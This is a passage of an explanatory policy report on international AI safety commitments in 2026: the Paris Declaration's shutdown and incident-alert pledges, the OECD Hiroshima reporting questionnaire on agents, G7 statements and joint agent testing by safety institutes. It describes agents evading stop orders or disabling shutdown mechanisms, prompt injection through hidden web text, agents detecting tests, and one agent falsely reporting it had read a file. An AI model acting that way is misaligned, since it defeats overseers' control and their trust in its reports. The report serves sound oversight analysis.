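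### Who signed in Paris

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people at the Élysée Palace and by video, including heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike the Call for Control, the declaration they discussed was signed by companies, which made promises of their own.

The list of government signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies.

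| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | Anthropic |
| Canada | Black Forest Labs |
| Finland | Cohere |
| France | Domyn |
| Japan | Hugging Face |
| Norway | Microsoft |
| The Netherlands | Mistral AI |
| Sierra Leone | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |

The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. It may have withdrawn, or the omission may be an editing mistake. The Dutch list also omits the civil society signatories, including LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

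In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian copy omits the last two words. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own publication, supports the longer wording. The difference has little practical effect because the promises that follow do not mention verification.

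Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Fifteen of the 20 countries on the September launch list, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the November list.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and none of them has publicly explained why. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. In late September, leading AI and technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). This suggests that the US administration prefers to leave safety to company promises, which may be why it did not sign a declaration about oversight by national authorities.

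### What governments and companies promised together

The declaration has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and alerts. Some sentences commit all signatories, and others name only "policy makers" or "developers of frontier models". The table applies five of the six questions to the main promises. It leaves out "by when" because the declaration contains no deadlines.

| Promise | Who must act? | How strong is the verb? | What must they do? | To which systems? | Who checks? |
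|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "Are committed to" | Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Frontier models | Nobody |
| Published findings | All signatories | "Agree" | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | The models they evaluate | Readers, who cannot see what is missing |
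| Alerts | All signatories | "Are committed to" in the heading, "recognize the value of" in the detail | Share information, with the method still open | Serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, without a definition | Nobody |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers | "Commit" | Offer secure and confidential channels | "Systemic risks", without a definition | Nobody |
| Shutdown | Developers of frontier models | "Commit" | Build mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control | Frontier models, including in training and internal use | Nobody |

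The evaluation framework is the part most clearly relevant to agents. It is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, such as in cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also to cover risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A common framework would let a government compare different companies' tests of autonomy. At present, each developer can choose its own tasks, scaffold and number of attempts, and any of these can change the result.

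The signatories jointly promise to establish the framework, so each will be able to blame the others if none exists in two years. They describe its contents in the conditional, saying it "would be supported by" common technical standards, tools and methods. They also recognise that the network of AI safety institutes can help to make results comparable, but do not assign it that task.

The signatories "agree" to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. The US State Department advises its negotiators to avoid that verb, among others, in non-binding texts. Outsiders could check this promise fairly easily by seeing whether a public repository exists. But the word "non-sensitive" weakens the promise, because the party that ran the evaluation decides what is sensitive. Some findings do need to stay secret, such as a working method for breaking into a bank, but a company might be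 tempted to classify a commercially embarrassing result as sensitive too. The declaration does not require a short public entry for every withheld finding. Such an entry, giving the finding's subject and the reason for withholding it, would make that temptation easier to resist.

All signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. How much this requires depends on which standards exist, and in a country without any, there is nothing to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, whose government did not sign, so the nine governments that signed can mainly influence what these companies do in those governments' own markets.

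### Alerts about "AI control incidents"

The third part of the declaration opens with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and the signatories call rapid alert systems essential to prevent a failure from spreading. The detailed wording is much weaker, because the signatories only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious ones. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

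The term "AI control incident" is new and potentially important because it covers events that ordinary cybersecurity reporting might miss. An agent could copy itself to an outside server, or keep working after an operator has told it to stop, without any human attacker or stolen data. However, the signatories do not define the term, so companies might disagree about whether it covers, for example, an agent that ignored a stop command for 30 seconds and then obeyed.

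They also mention "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, and AI developers could too. If one laboratory's agent found a way around a common type of test environment, other laboratories would want to know before their own agents did the same. To help them, an alert would have to identify the model and describe what it did, what access it had and how its operators stopped it. A company may hesitate to share so much with competitors, or to write down something that could later be used in a lawsuit.

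The Paris wording requires much less than the invented incident-reporting clause used earlier, which set a 72-hour deadline and named an office. Under the Paris wording, a company that reported nothing and a government that set up no reporting system could both still say they recognise the value of reporting.

### What the governments promised

The governments' clearest promise is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others who have reasonable grounds can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

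A government could set up a channel within months by giving an existing regulator an encrypted reporting system and a few trained staff. Removing the fear of retaliation is harder because it takes employment law that prevents a company from dismissing anyone who reports, and probably rules that override confidentiality agreements. Outsiders could check both, since laws and reporting offices are public.

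This promise also matters for shutdown. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has a working way to stop a model that only its own staff use. An engineer may know that the mechanism failed its last test, and a safe reporting channel may be the only way for a regulator to find out. Unfortunately, many of these engineers work in the United States. An employee in San Francisco could perhaps write to an office in London or Paris, but neither the British nor the French government could protect that person's job.

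The governments' other specific sentence is about compensation. They "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, both to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. The guesthouse owners in Lisbon would get no help from it. The harm did cross a border, but two lost nights are not large-scale damage, and the sentence does not create any legal framework.

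### What the developers promised

Developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outside evaluators limited access could argue that the second phrase allows it to continue as before.

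In September's Call for Control, the leaders called for mandatory pre-deployment testing and sufficient access for evaluators. The Paris Declaration, which companies signed for themselves, omits the words "mandatory", "pre-deployment" and "sufficient access". Five governments signed both. The softer wording may still achieve more because companies have publicly accepted it, but the declaration does not show that they agreed to what the leaders had asked for.

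On internal governance, the developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, and red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses. They commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

It is also unclear which of the nine companies these sentences cover, because the declaration does not define frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic plainly develop them, but Hugging Face mainly hosts models made by others, and Synthesia makes AI video software. Either of the latter two could reasonably have signed believing that the developers' pledges did not apply to it.

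### What keeping the shutdown pledge would take

The developers promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms", such as restrictions, pauses and shutdowns, that can stop any model operations "within their control". The pledge also covers models that are still in training or used only by the company's own staff.

To see how much work this involves, suppose that the travel app has 40,000 copies of its booking agent running, all on one developer's frontier model. Hidden text on a popular review site begins steering them towards a guesthouse that does not exist, and the developer wants to stop the agents.

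Someone at the developer first needs the authority to give the order at any hour, without waiting for a meeting about lost revenue. The developer then has to find the right copies. Each one is a separate session sending requests to the developer's servers, probably with an access key that belongs to the travel company. Refusing every request with that key would stop all 40,000 at their next step. Switching off the whole model would also stop them, but it would halt agents in hospitals and warehouses that have no connection to the review site. A company that can only switch off the whole model will be reluctant to do so, which is a good reason for the declaration to include restrictions and pauses.

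Some copies will have passed part of the job to other agents, which may use different keys or run on another developer's model. The stop order has to reach every agent that was delegated work, or the payment agent may keep running after the booking agent has stopped. The developer also has to block restarts, because server software commonly relaunches a program that has stopped unexpectedly.

Shutdown is also difficult when agents are partway through a task. When the order arrives, one agent may have paid for a flight but not yet received the ticket, and another may have cancelled a traveller's old room but not yet booked the new one. Stopping both agents instantly would strand the travellers. Letting each agent finish its current action would be better for them, but it is risky if the agent itself is the problem. A safer design stops the model at once, then has people, or a simple program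 that reads the log, complete or reverse each open transaction. This only works if the agent logs each intended action before taking it.

Shutdown also cannot undo actions the agents have completed, such as deposits already in the fraudster's account. If an agent wrote a small script and scheduled it on a rented server, the script will keep running after the model is shut down.

The shutdown mechanism must also be out of the agent's reach. This matters most in internal use, where agents may write and run code on the developer's own systems. If an agent has permission to change those systems, it could disable the mechanism by mistake or because stopping would keep it from completing its task. The developer therefore needs to run the mechanism on separate equipment, with credentials that no agent holds, and to rehearse using it. Stopping a training run is easier in one respect, since engineers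 can save the model's state and resume later. But leaving thousands of chips idle is expensive, and the pressure to continue is strongest when a run is going well.

The pledge usefully covers training and internal use. A rule that began at public release would not apply during the period when only the developer knows what a model can do.

### What "within their control" leaves out

How much a developer can stop depends on where the model is running.

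| Where the model runs | What the developer can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| On its own servers, for training or internal use | End the run or cut off every copy | Actions already finished outside the company |
| On its own servers, for customers | Refuse requests from one customer or from all | The customer's scaffold, which may switch to another model |
| On a customer's servers, under a licence | Ask the customer to stop, or withdraw the licence | The running copies, unless it kept a technical means of disabling them |
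| On anyone's computer, from published weights | Stop distributing the file and publish a warning | Every copy already downloaded |

The customer's scaffold, which is easy to overlook, runs on the travel company's computers and contains the plan, the card number and the list of remaining tasks. If the travel company has set it up to use a second model whenever the first is unavailable, the shutdown will interrupt the agent for less than a second. The agent will then continue with the second model, even though the developer has kept its pledge.

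It is unclear whether the pledge covers a licensed copy of a model running on a customer's own servers. A bank may want such a copy so that no outsider can see its data or switch off its systems. The developer could build in a remote switch, which would bring the model within its control, or leave it out and argue that the pledge does not apply. The declaration does not favour either choice. A contract could fill the gap by requiring the customer to have its own shutdown mechanism and to use it within a set time of a warning.

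Open-weight models are the largest omission. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can run the model without permission and nobody can recall it. Hugging Face could remove a dangerous model from its site, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it. A developer could cut off those of the more than 135,000 exposed OpenClaw installations mentioned earlier that send requests to its servers, but not any that run on downloaded weights.

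The developers do address open weights, but with a much weaker verb. They "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove or bypass a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that edits the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. They also acknowledge the importance of tackling this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. For example, outside researchers can study an open model far more closely than one they can only send questions to. But the developers don't commit to any action here, and the sentence concerns safeguards against misuse, which can all be in place on a model running an agent that nobody can stop.

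The limit is justified because no company can honestly promise to shut down a computer that belongs to someone else, and a pledge without it would have been false on the day of signing. But the duty shrinks as the developer gives up control. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has to build a working shutdown mechanism for every customer, while one that publishes the weights has to build one only for its own copies. The declaration would have been better if developers had also promised to assess, before releasing weights, what harm could follow once they could no longer stop the model.

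A more basic gap is that the developers promise to have a shutdown mechanism but don't say when they will use it. A company could build an excellent one, watch an agent break into another firm's network, decide to let the experiment continue, and still have kept its promise. To check the commitment, outsiders would need at least a list of events that require a stop, the longest acceptable time between the order to stop and the agent's last action, and the results of regular drills.

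### The criticisms and the replies

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) raised a similar objection to the declaration as a whole. It argued that the text is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had already campaigned for such limits in 2025, when it helped organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Supporters of the call warned that developers were giving AI systems more autonomy even after some systems had behaved deceptively. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, as the other organisers.

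According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the campaign wanted any global agreement to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can test, and an independent body to oversee it. The Paris Declaration has no prohibitions and no such body, and it mentions verification once. The Call for Control has no prohibitions either, but it does a little better because the institution that the leaders want to explore would enable verification and respond to capability thresholds. Gizmodo also mocked the campaigners for leaving the details to governments, which is a fair criticism because negotiations usually fail over the details.

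Macron presented the Paris meeting as securing commitments on three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. In a post that day, he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" and that each participant's commitment would guarantee security. This overstates the result, because the American Treasury Secretary took part but his government did not sign, and on alerts the signatories mostly recognised that a system would be valuable. A stronger point in the declaration's favour is that rival companies accepted a common text covering training and internal use, which governments could later turn into specific rules.

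Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States and China. Enforcement is weak for all signatories. The two countries' absence matters less for the American companies that did sign, since their promises apply wherever they train their models. It matters a great deal for open-weight models, because neither Alibaba, whose Qwen model underlies the Southeast Asian system described earlier, nor any other Chinese developer has signed.

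The Call for Control drew a milder response. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the calls for coordination that leaders made at the UN that week. He added in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions. The leaders would probably agree, and Carney has proposed an international "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Discussing the absence of the United States, Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he hears its president say that only beating China matters, and that other leaders therefore have to ask where they can take responsibility themselves. That is a reasonable defence of starting without the United States, but it does not explain why these leaders asked companies, other governments and the UN to act while making no promises of their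 own.

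## Public reporting by developers under the Hiroshima AI Process

In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risks. Since February 2025, companies can make such disclosures by answering a standard questionnaire about how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023, and has included questions about agents since May 2026.

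### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October they issued two voluntary texts for organisations that develop advanced AI, a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, summarises the code's 11 actions. Under six of them, developers should identify risks, watch for weaknesses after release, report publicly, share information, secure their systems and make AI-generated content traceable. The other five cover internal governance, safety research, global challenges, technical standards and safeguards on input data.

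Outsiders still could not easily see which companies followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring its voluntary use and then asked the OECD to work out how, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened the finished version on 7 February 2025. The monitoring consists of companies' own answers to this questionnaire.

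### Making a report

An organisation may file a report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to an OECD FAQ. It doesn't have to build frontier models. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, quotes a definition of advanced AI that would cover almost any system that produces predictions, content or decisions. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed in the first round, alongside OpenAI and Google.

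Suppose the company behind the travel app is eligible and decides to report on its booking agent. In the current version, it first states its role. It built the agent on another developer's model and runs the agent itself, so it ticks "application developer" and "deployer". It then answers questions in seven sections, on finding risks, managing them, publishing information, internal governance, labelling AI content, safety research and benefits to society. Most questions offer boxes to tick, often with space for an explanation.

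The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full and displays the company's name and logo, with a warning that doing so does not endorse the company or certify that it complies with the code.

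The only consequence for a company that never files a report is that it does not appear on the list. The OECD may remove a company that has filed if it goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, or acts in ways that do not match its report. If the travel company reported that it logs every action and a Portuguese court later found no logs, the OECD would have grounds to delist it. But the rules do not specify who would look for such mismatches, and delisting would not get the guesthouse owners their money.

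A report can be vague as long as it answers every question. The OECD may privately ask a company for supporting information, which gives it some way to press for detail, but readers would not see what the company provided.

### What the first reports contained

The number of first-round reports depends on when they were counted. The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covers 20 organisations. Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, and the OECD now counts 25.

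The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first analysis, notes that companies with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations disclosed when they used AI, but few had adopted technical labels such as watermarks. Several found that writing the report clarified who was responsible for what among their engineers, lawyers and executives, a benefit that doesn't depend on outsiders reading the report.

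Outside readers benefited less from the reports. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, nine were Japanese and seven American, and 18 had at least 250 employees. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers could therefore find that one described its ethics committee and the other described a single product.

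The researchers found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside pages, which companies can later change. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and referred readers to documents they had already published.

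The first questionnaire was partly at fault because many of its questions covered only whether an organisation did something. It also had no question about agents, so a company could have answered all 39 questions without mentioning that its software makes purchases for people.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but participating companies objected strongly. They argued that a company that admitted a weakness would score below one that hid it. This is a good argument against scoring unverified reports but a weaker one against asking every company the same specific questions, which would let customers draw their own comparisons. Bogen and colleagues point out that without such comparisons, a company with better practices than its rivals does little for its reputation by reporting them.

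### What version 2.0 asks about agents

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small companies, separates developers from deployers and keeps pace with new technology, "including agentic AI".

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* has 31 numbered questions. One is entirely about agents, and several others also cover them. The table lists the most specific of these questions.

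| Question | What a company can report | What the answer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | It looks for risks specific to agents and for risks from several agents interacting | What it found |
| 11 | It considers agents' security when it analyses possible attacks | Whether an attack succeeded in tests |
| 13 | It can interrupt an agent, override its permission to use tools or revoke its delegated authority | How fast this works, and whether anyone has rehearsed it |
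| 14 | It develops or deploys agentic AI, and limits, oversees, monitors or logs what the agents do | Which actions need approval, and how long it keeps the logs |
| 26 | It tells users when a system acts for them, for instance by making a purchase | Whether the seller also knows |

Other questions invite companies to describe how they assess agents' risks, manage them or publish information about them. Question 2 also asks companies that assess interactions between agents to explain how they do it. This is one of the few places in an international text where a developer has to consider what its agent might do to someone else's agent.

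Question 14 is clearer about controls than about which systems it covers. It describes agentic AI as systems that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools", which includes a single booking agent. However, an endnote repeats the OECD's distinction between an AI agent and agentic AI, which generally means several coordinated agents. The travel company could answer "yes" based on the question's description or "no" based on the endnote, and answering "no" would let it skip the follow-up question about controls.

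Tick boxes make reports easier to compare, as Bogen and colleagues recommended, but they can also make different practices look the same. A company that requires approval for every payment and one that provides a stop button nobody monitors could both tick the box for human oversight. Version 2.0 has a field for the metrics a company uses, but companies are instructed to name the metric and leave out the score. There are no questions about how a guesthouse could verify whose agent it is dealing with, or who would compensate its owners.

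The "not currently implemented" box may be the most informative, because a company that ticks it publicly admits that it runs agents without these controls. Few companies will want to do this, so customers should probably count that honesty in the company's favour.

By the launch of version 2.0, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which filed in the first round, were not on the list the OECD published the next day, though they could still file at any time. The next analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026 and should give the first comparison of what companies report about their agents.

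### The Friends Group's plan for 2026

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 as a voluntary group of countries that support the process. By March 2026 it had 66 countries and regions and 38 partner organisations, mostly companies and international bodies. The group announced an Action Plan for the coming year at a meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March. Only 34 of the 66 countries and regions took part in the meeting, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

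The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's plan (2026) is voluntary. Its main part lists workshops, training, shared information and a study of how different governance frameworks fit together, but does not mention agents. In an annex, governments, companies and other organisations describe their projects in 20 entries. Only one mentions agents. In that entry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says it "would like to lead a sharing session on agentic AI risks" and ways to manage them. Participants could suggest real deployments as case studies for Singapore's voluntary framework, described earlier.

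The plan's text does not support the claim in academic writing that it extended the Hiroshima process to agentic AI. One member offered to hold a session, and the case studies would go into a Singaporean guide, not the Hiroshima code. The extension came ten weeks later, when the OECD launched version 2.0 with its questions on agents. The confusion may have arisen because the OECD had announced the pilot of that version at the same Tokyo meeting.

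The six questions show how far apart the two are.

| Question | Reporting framework, version 2.0 | Singapore's session in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Organisations that choose to file | IMDA |
| How strong is the verb? | "Must", but only for those that file | "Would like to" |
| What must they do? | Publish answers about how they manage risk | Lead a session on agents' risks |
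| To which systems? | Advanced AI, with definitions of AI agents and agentic AI | Agentic AI, without a definition |
| By when? | Every 12 months | Within the plan's year |
| Who checks? | The OECD, for completeness only | Nobody |

The framework has a deadline, a definition and a body that receives the reports, which most of the declarations in earlier sections lack. Its weakness is that a company can avoid all of this by not filing a report. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belongs to the partner group, welcomed the first reports but told G7 leaders in 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection. It asked for enforceable rules, including a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control.

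### What G7 ministers and leaders said about agents

The G7's governments have themselves said little about agents. At a meeting in Montréal in December 2025, their industry and digital ministers encouraged the OECD to help readers understand the published reports, but their declaration, G7 (2025), does not mention agents.

Digital ministers met again in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the launch of version 2.0. They commended the new framework and welcomed the Friends Group's plan. They mentioned agents only in a passage on energy and resources. There, the G7 ministers "note the efforts" of the French presidency on a policy paper about agentic AI, but "note", like "recognise", does not commit them to anything.

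*Agentic AI* (2026), by Inria, France's national institute for digital research, draws on a consultation of 30 companies and workshops with more than 80 people from all G7 countries. It recommends logging an agent's instructions, its memory and every tool it calls, because an agent that remembers past work can be hard to audit later. It also recommends that operators regularly test whether people can still intervene. Such logs would give the guesthouse owners in Lisbon much of the evidence they need, if a court could obtain them.

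Inria's researchers prefer to clarify existing legal rules before writing new ones. They rank nine priorities for governments by urgency, with national sovereignty first, a clear definition of agentic AI second and agents' cybersecurity seventh. Cybersecurity's low rank is surprising, since outsiders can hijack an agent with a line of hidden text. The ranking suggests that European governments were worried about depending on American suppliers.

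That worry also shaped the leaders' summit in Evian on 15–17 June. Days earlier, the US government had barred non-Americans from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic had suspended both models for everyone. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Much of the discussion was about access, and leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026).

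Before the summit, Kenddrick Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola, scholars at the London School of Economics and Oxford, had asked the leaders to have G7 countries accept one another's safety assessments of high-risk agents before deployment and set up shared reporting of incidents involving agents in critical sectors. They compared unregulated agents to thousands of self-driving cars on roads without common traffic rules, where interactions among the cars are a greater danger than any one faulty car.

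The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) includes neither request. It has one paragraph on frontier models and does not mention agents. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's risks and opportunities, and ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The experts could respond by exchanging reports of hijacked agents, but they could also fulfil the request without discussing agents.

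Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders also agreed to share data and to use impartial evaluations and common standards to assess AI models. The growth statement does not contain that wording. It would come closer to what the three scholars wanted, although it concerns models and algorithmic systems in general.

The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI again at an online meeting on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair issued a statement raising the option of a high-level expert group. Whether such a group addresses AI agents may depend on the United States, which will chair the G7 in 2027.

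## Joint testing of agents and joint security guidance

In the first Hiroshima reports, companies described their own safety tests but rarely gave results. Government institutes from several countries have since tested agents together and published the results. Most of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

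### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024 and described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego, the network was renamed and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

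MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the network dropped "safety" from its name. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and a focus on the science of measurement, which should build public trust and help people adopt AI. This does not explain why the network removed "safety". The British and American members had already done the same earlier in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A name about measurement was probably easier for the US government to accept, and the United States is still a member.

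The members have agreed on how to run a good test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what they are testing before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. No member promised to test a particular model or to keep failing products off the market. The members also left open how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. That is a large gap for agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on its scaffold, tools and permissions as well as its model.

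The first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice* (2026), is for outside evaluators and covers tests that software can grade. It excludes tests of agents because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments in which agents run. The network's members chose agents as a priority for their next guidance at a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until that guidance is published, the tests the members have already run are the best evidence of how they would test agents.

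### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

The network published its first joint test of agents in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led a separate part on hacking.

For fraud and leaks, the institutes gave agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money or data could go astray. The tasks put them in three kinds of situation:

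- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a prompt injection telling the agent to send money or private data to a stranger. The agent passes if the instruction has no effect and it does not refuse the original job.
- The user asks for something harmless that is unclear or has a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it does the job safely or asks a sensible question.

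The institutes tested two unnamed models, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models are less safe when acting as agents than in conversation.

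Not every failure was harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate a tool. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. Poor skills could also limit harm. Canada's institute found that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they could not use the translated tools. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve.

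The pass rate was slightly higher in English overall, but the institutes found no consistent pattern across languages. They did not test Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, which ASEAN's planned testing could cover.

People and two other AI models graded the agents' work, to test whether software could replace human graders. The better model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. For instance, if an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, a person would fail it for having started, while a model might pass it because it had not finished.

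### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

A tester can grade a chatbot on its answer to a question, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and a fault in the test at any step can change the result. The hacking part of the exercise produced several examples of this. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two openly released models 79 fairly easy puzzles and 40 professional-level ones, with ten attempts at each. To solve a puzzle, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text.

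In one puzzle, the agent was told to read "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". That mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. The puzzles were still solvable, but the published success rates may be too low.

Tool settings also affect test results. When the testers removed one of the agents' two main tools, success fell only slightly because the agents did the same work with the other, but they used far more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). On the easier puzzles, one model used 13 times as many tokens without its Python tool, and the other 120 times as many. With a tight token limit, the same agents would have looked much less capable. Raising an already high limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference.

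One of the two models also did worse at a higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their results but Model F in their summary. Such inconsistencies can make even a careful report on agents hard to use.

Results vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. Of the 79 easier puzzles, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same with 45. A tester who tried each puzzle once would have recorded only a success or a failure for each of these.

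An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. One agent, told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and then advised using "such simulations" responsibly. Obviously fake details, such as the phone number 123-45678-9, reveal a test. An agent that suspects a simulation may behave better or worse than it would with a real customer, and testers cannot tell which from the score.

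Testers have to read the whole record of what an agent did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that could not open a file containing a company's data-sharing policy. The agent reported that it had read the file, invented a policy and followed that instead. A grader who saw only the agent's final message would have had no reason to doubt it.

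### An illustration: one agent, six failure rates

As an example with invented numbers, suppose testers give the travel app's booking agent ten tasks. It always completes four of them and completes another four half the time, with each attempt independent of the others. The remaining two require the traveller's calendar, so the agent always completes them if the testers connect the calendar and always fails them otherwise.

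| How the testers count | Failure rate without the calendar | Failure rate with the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 40% | 20% |
| Three attempts, and one success is enough | 25% | 5% |
| Three attempts, and all must succeed | 55% | 35% |

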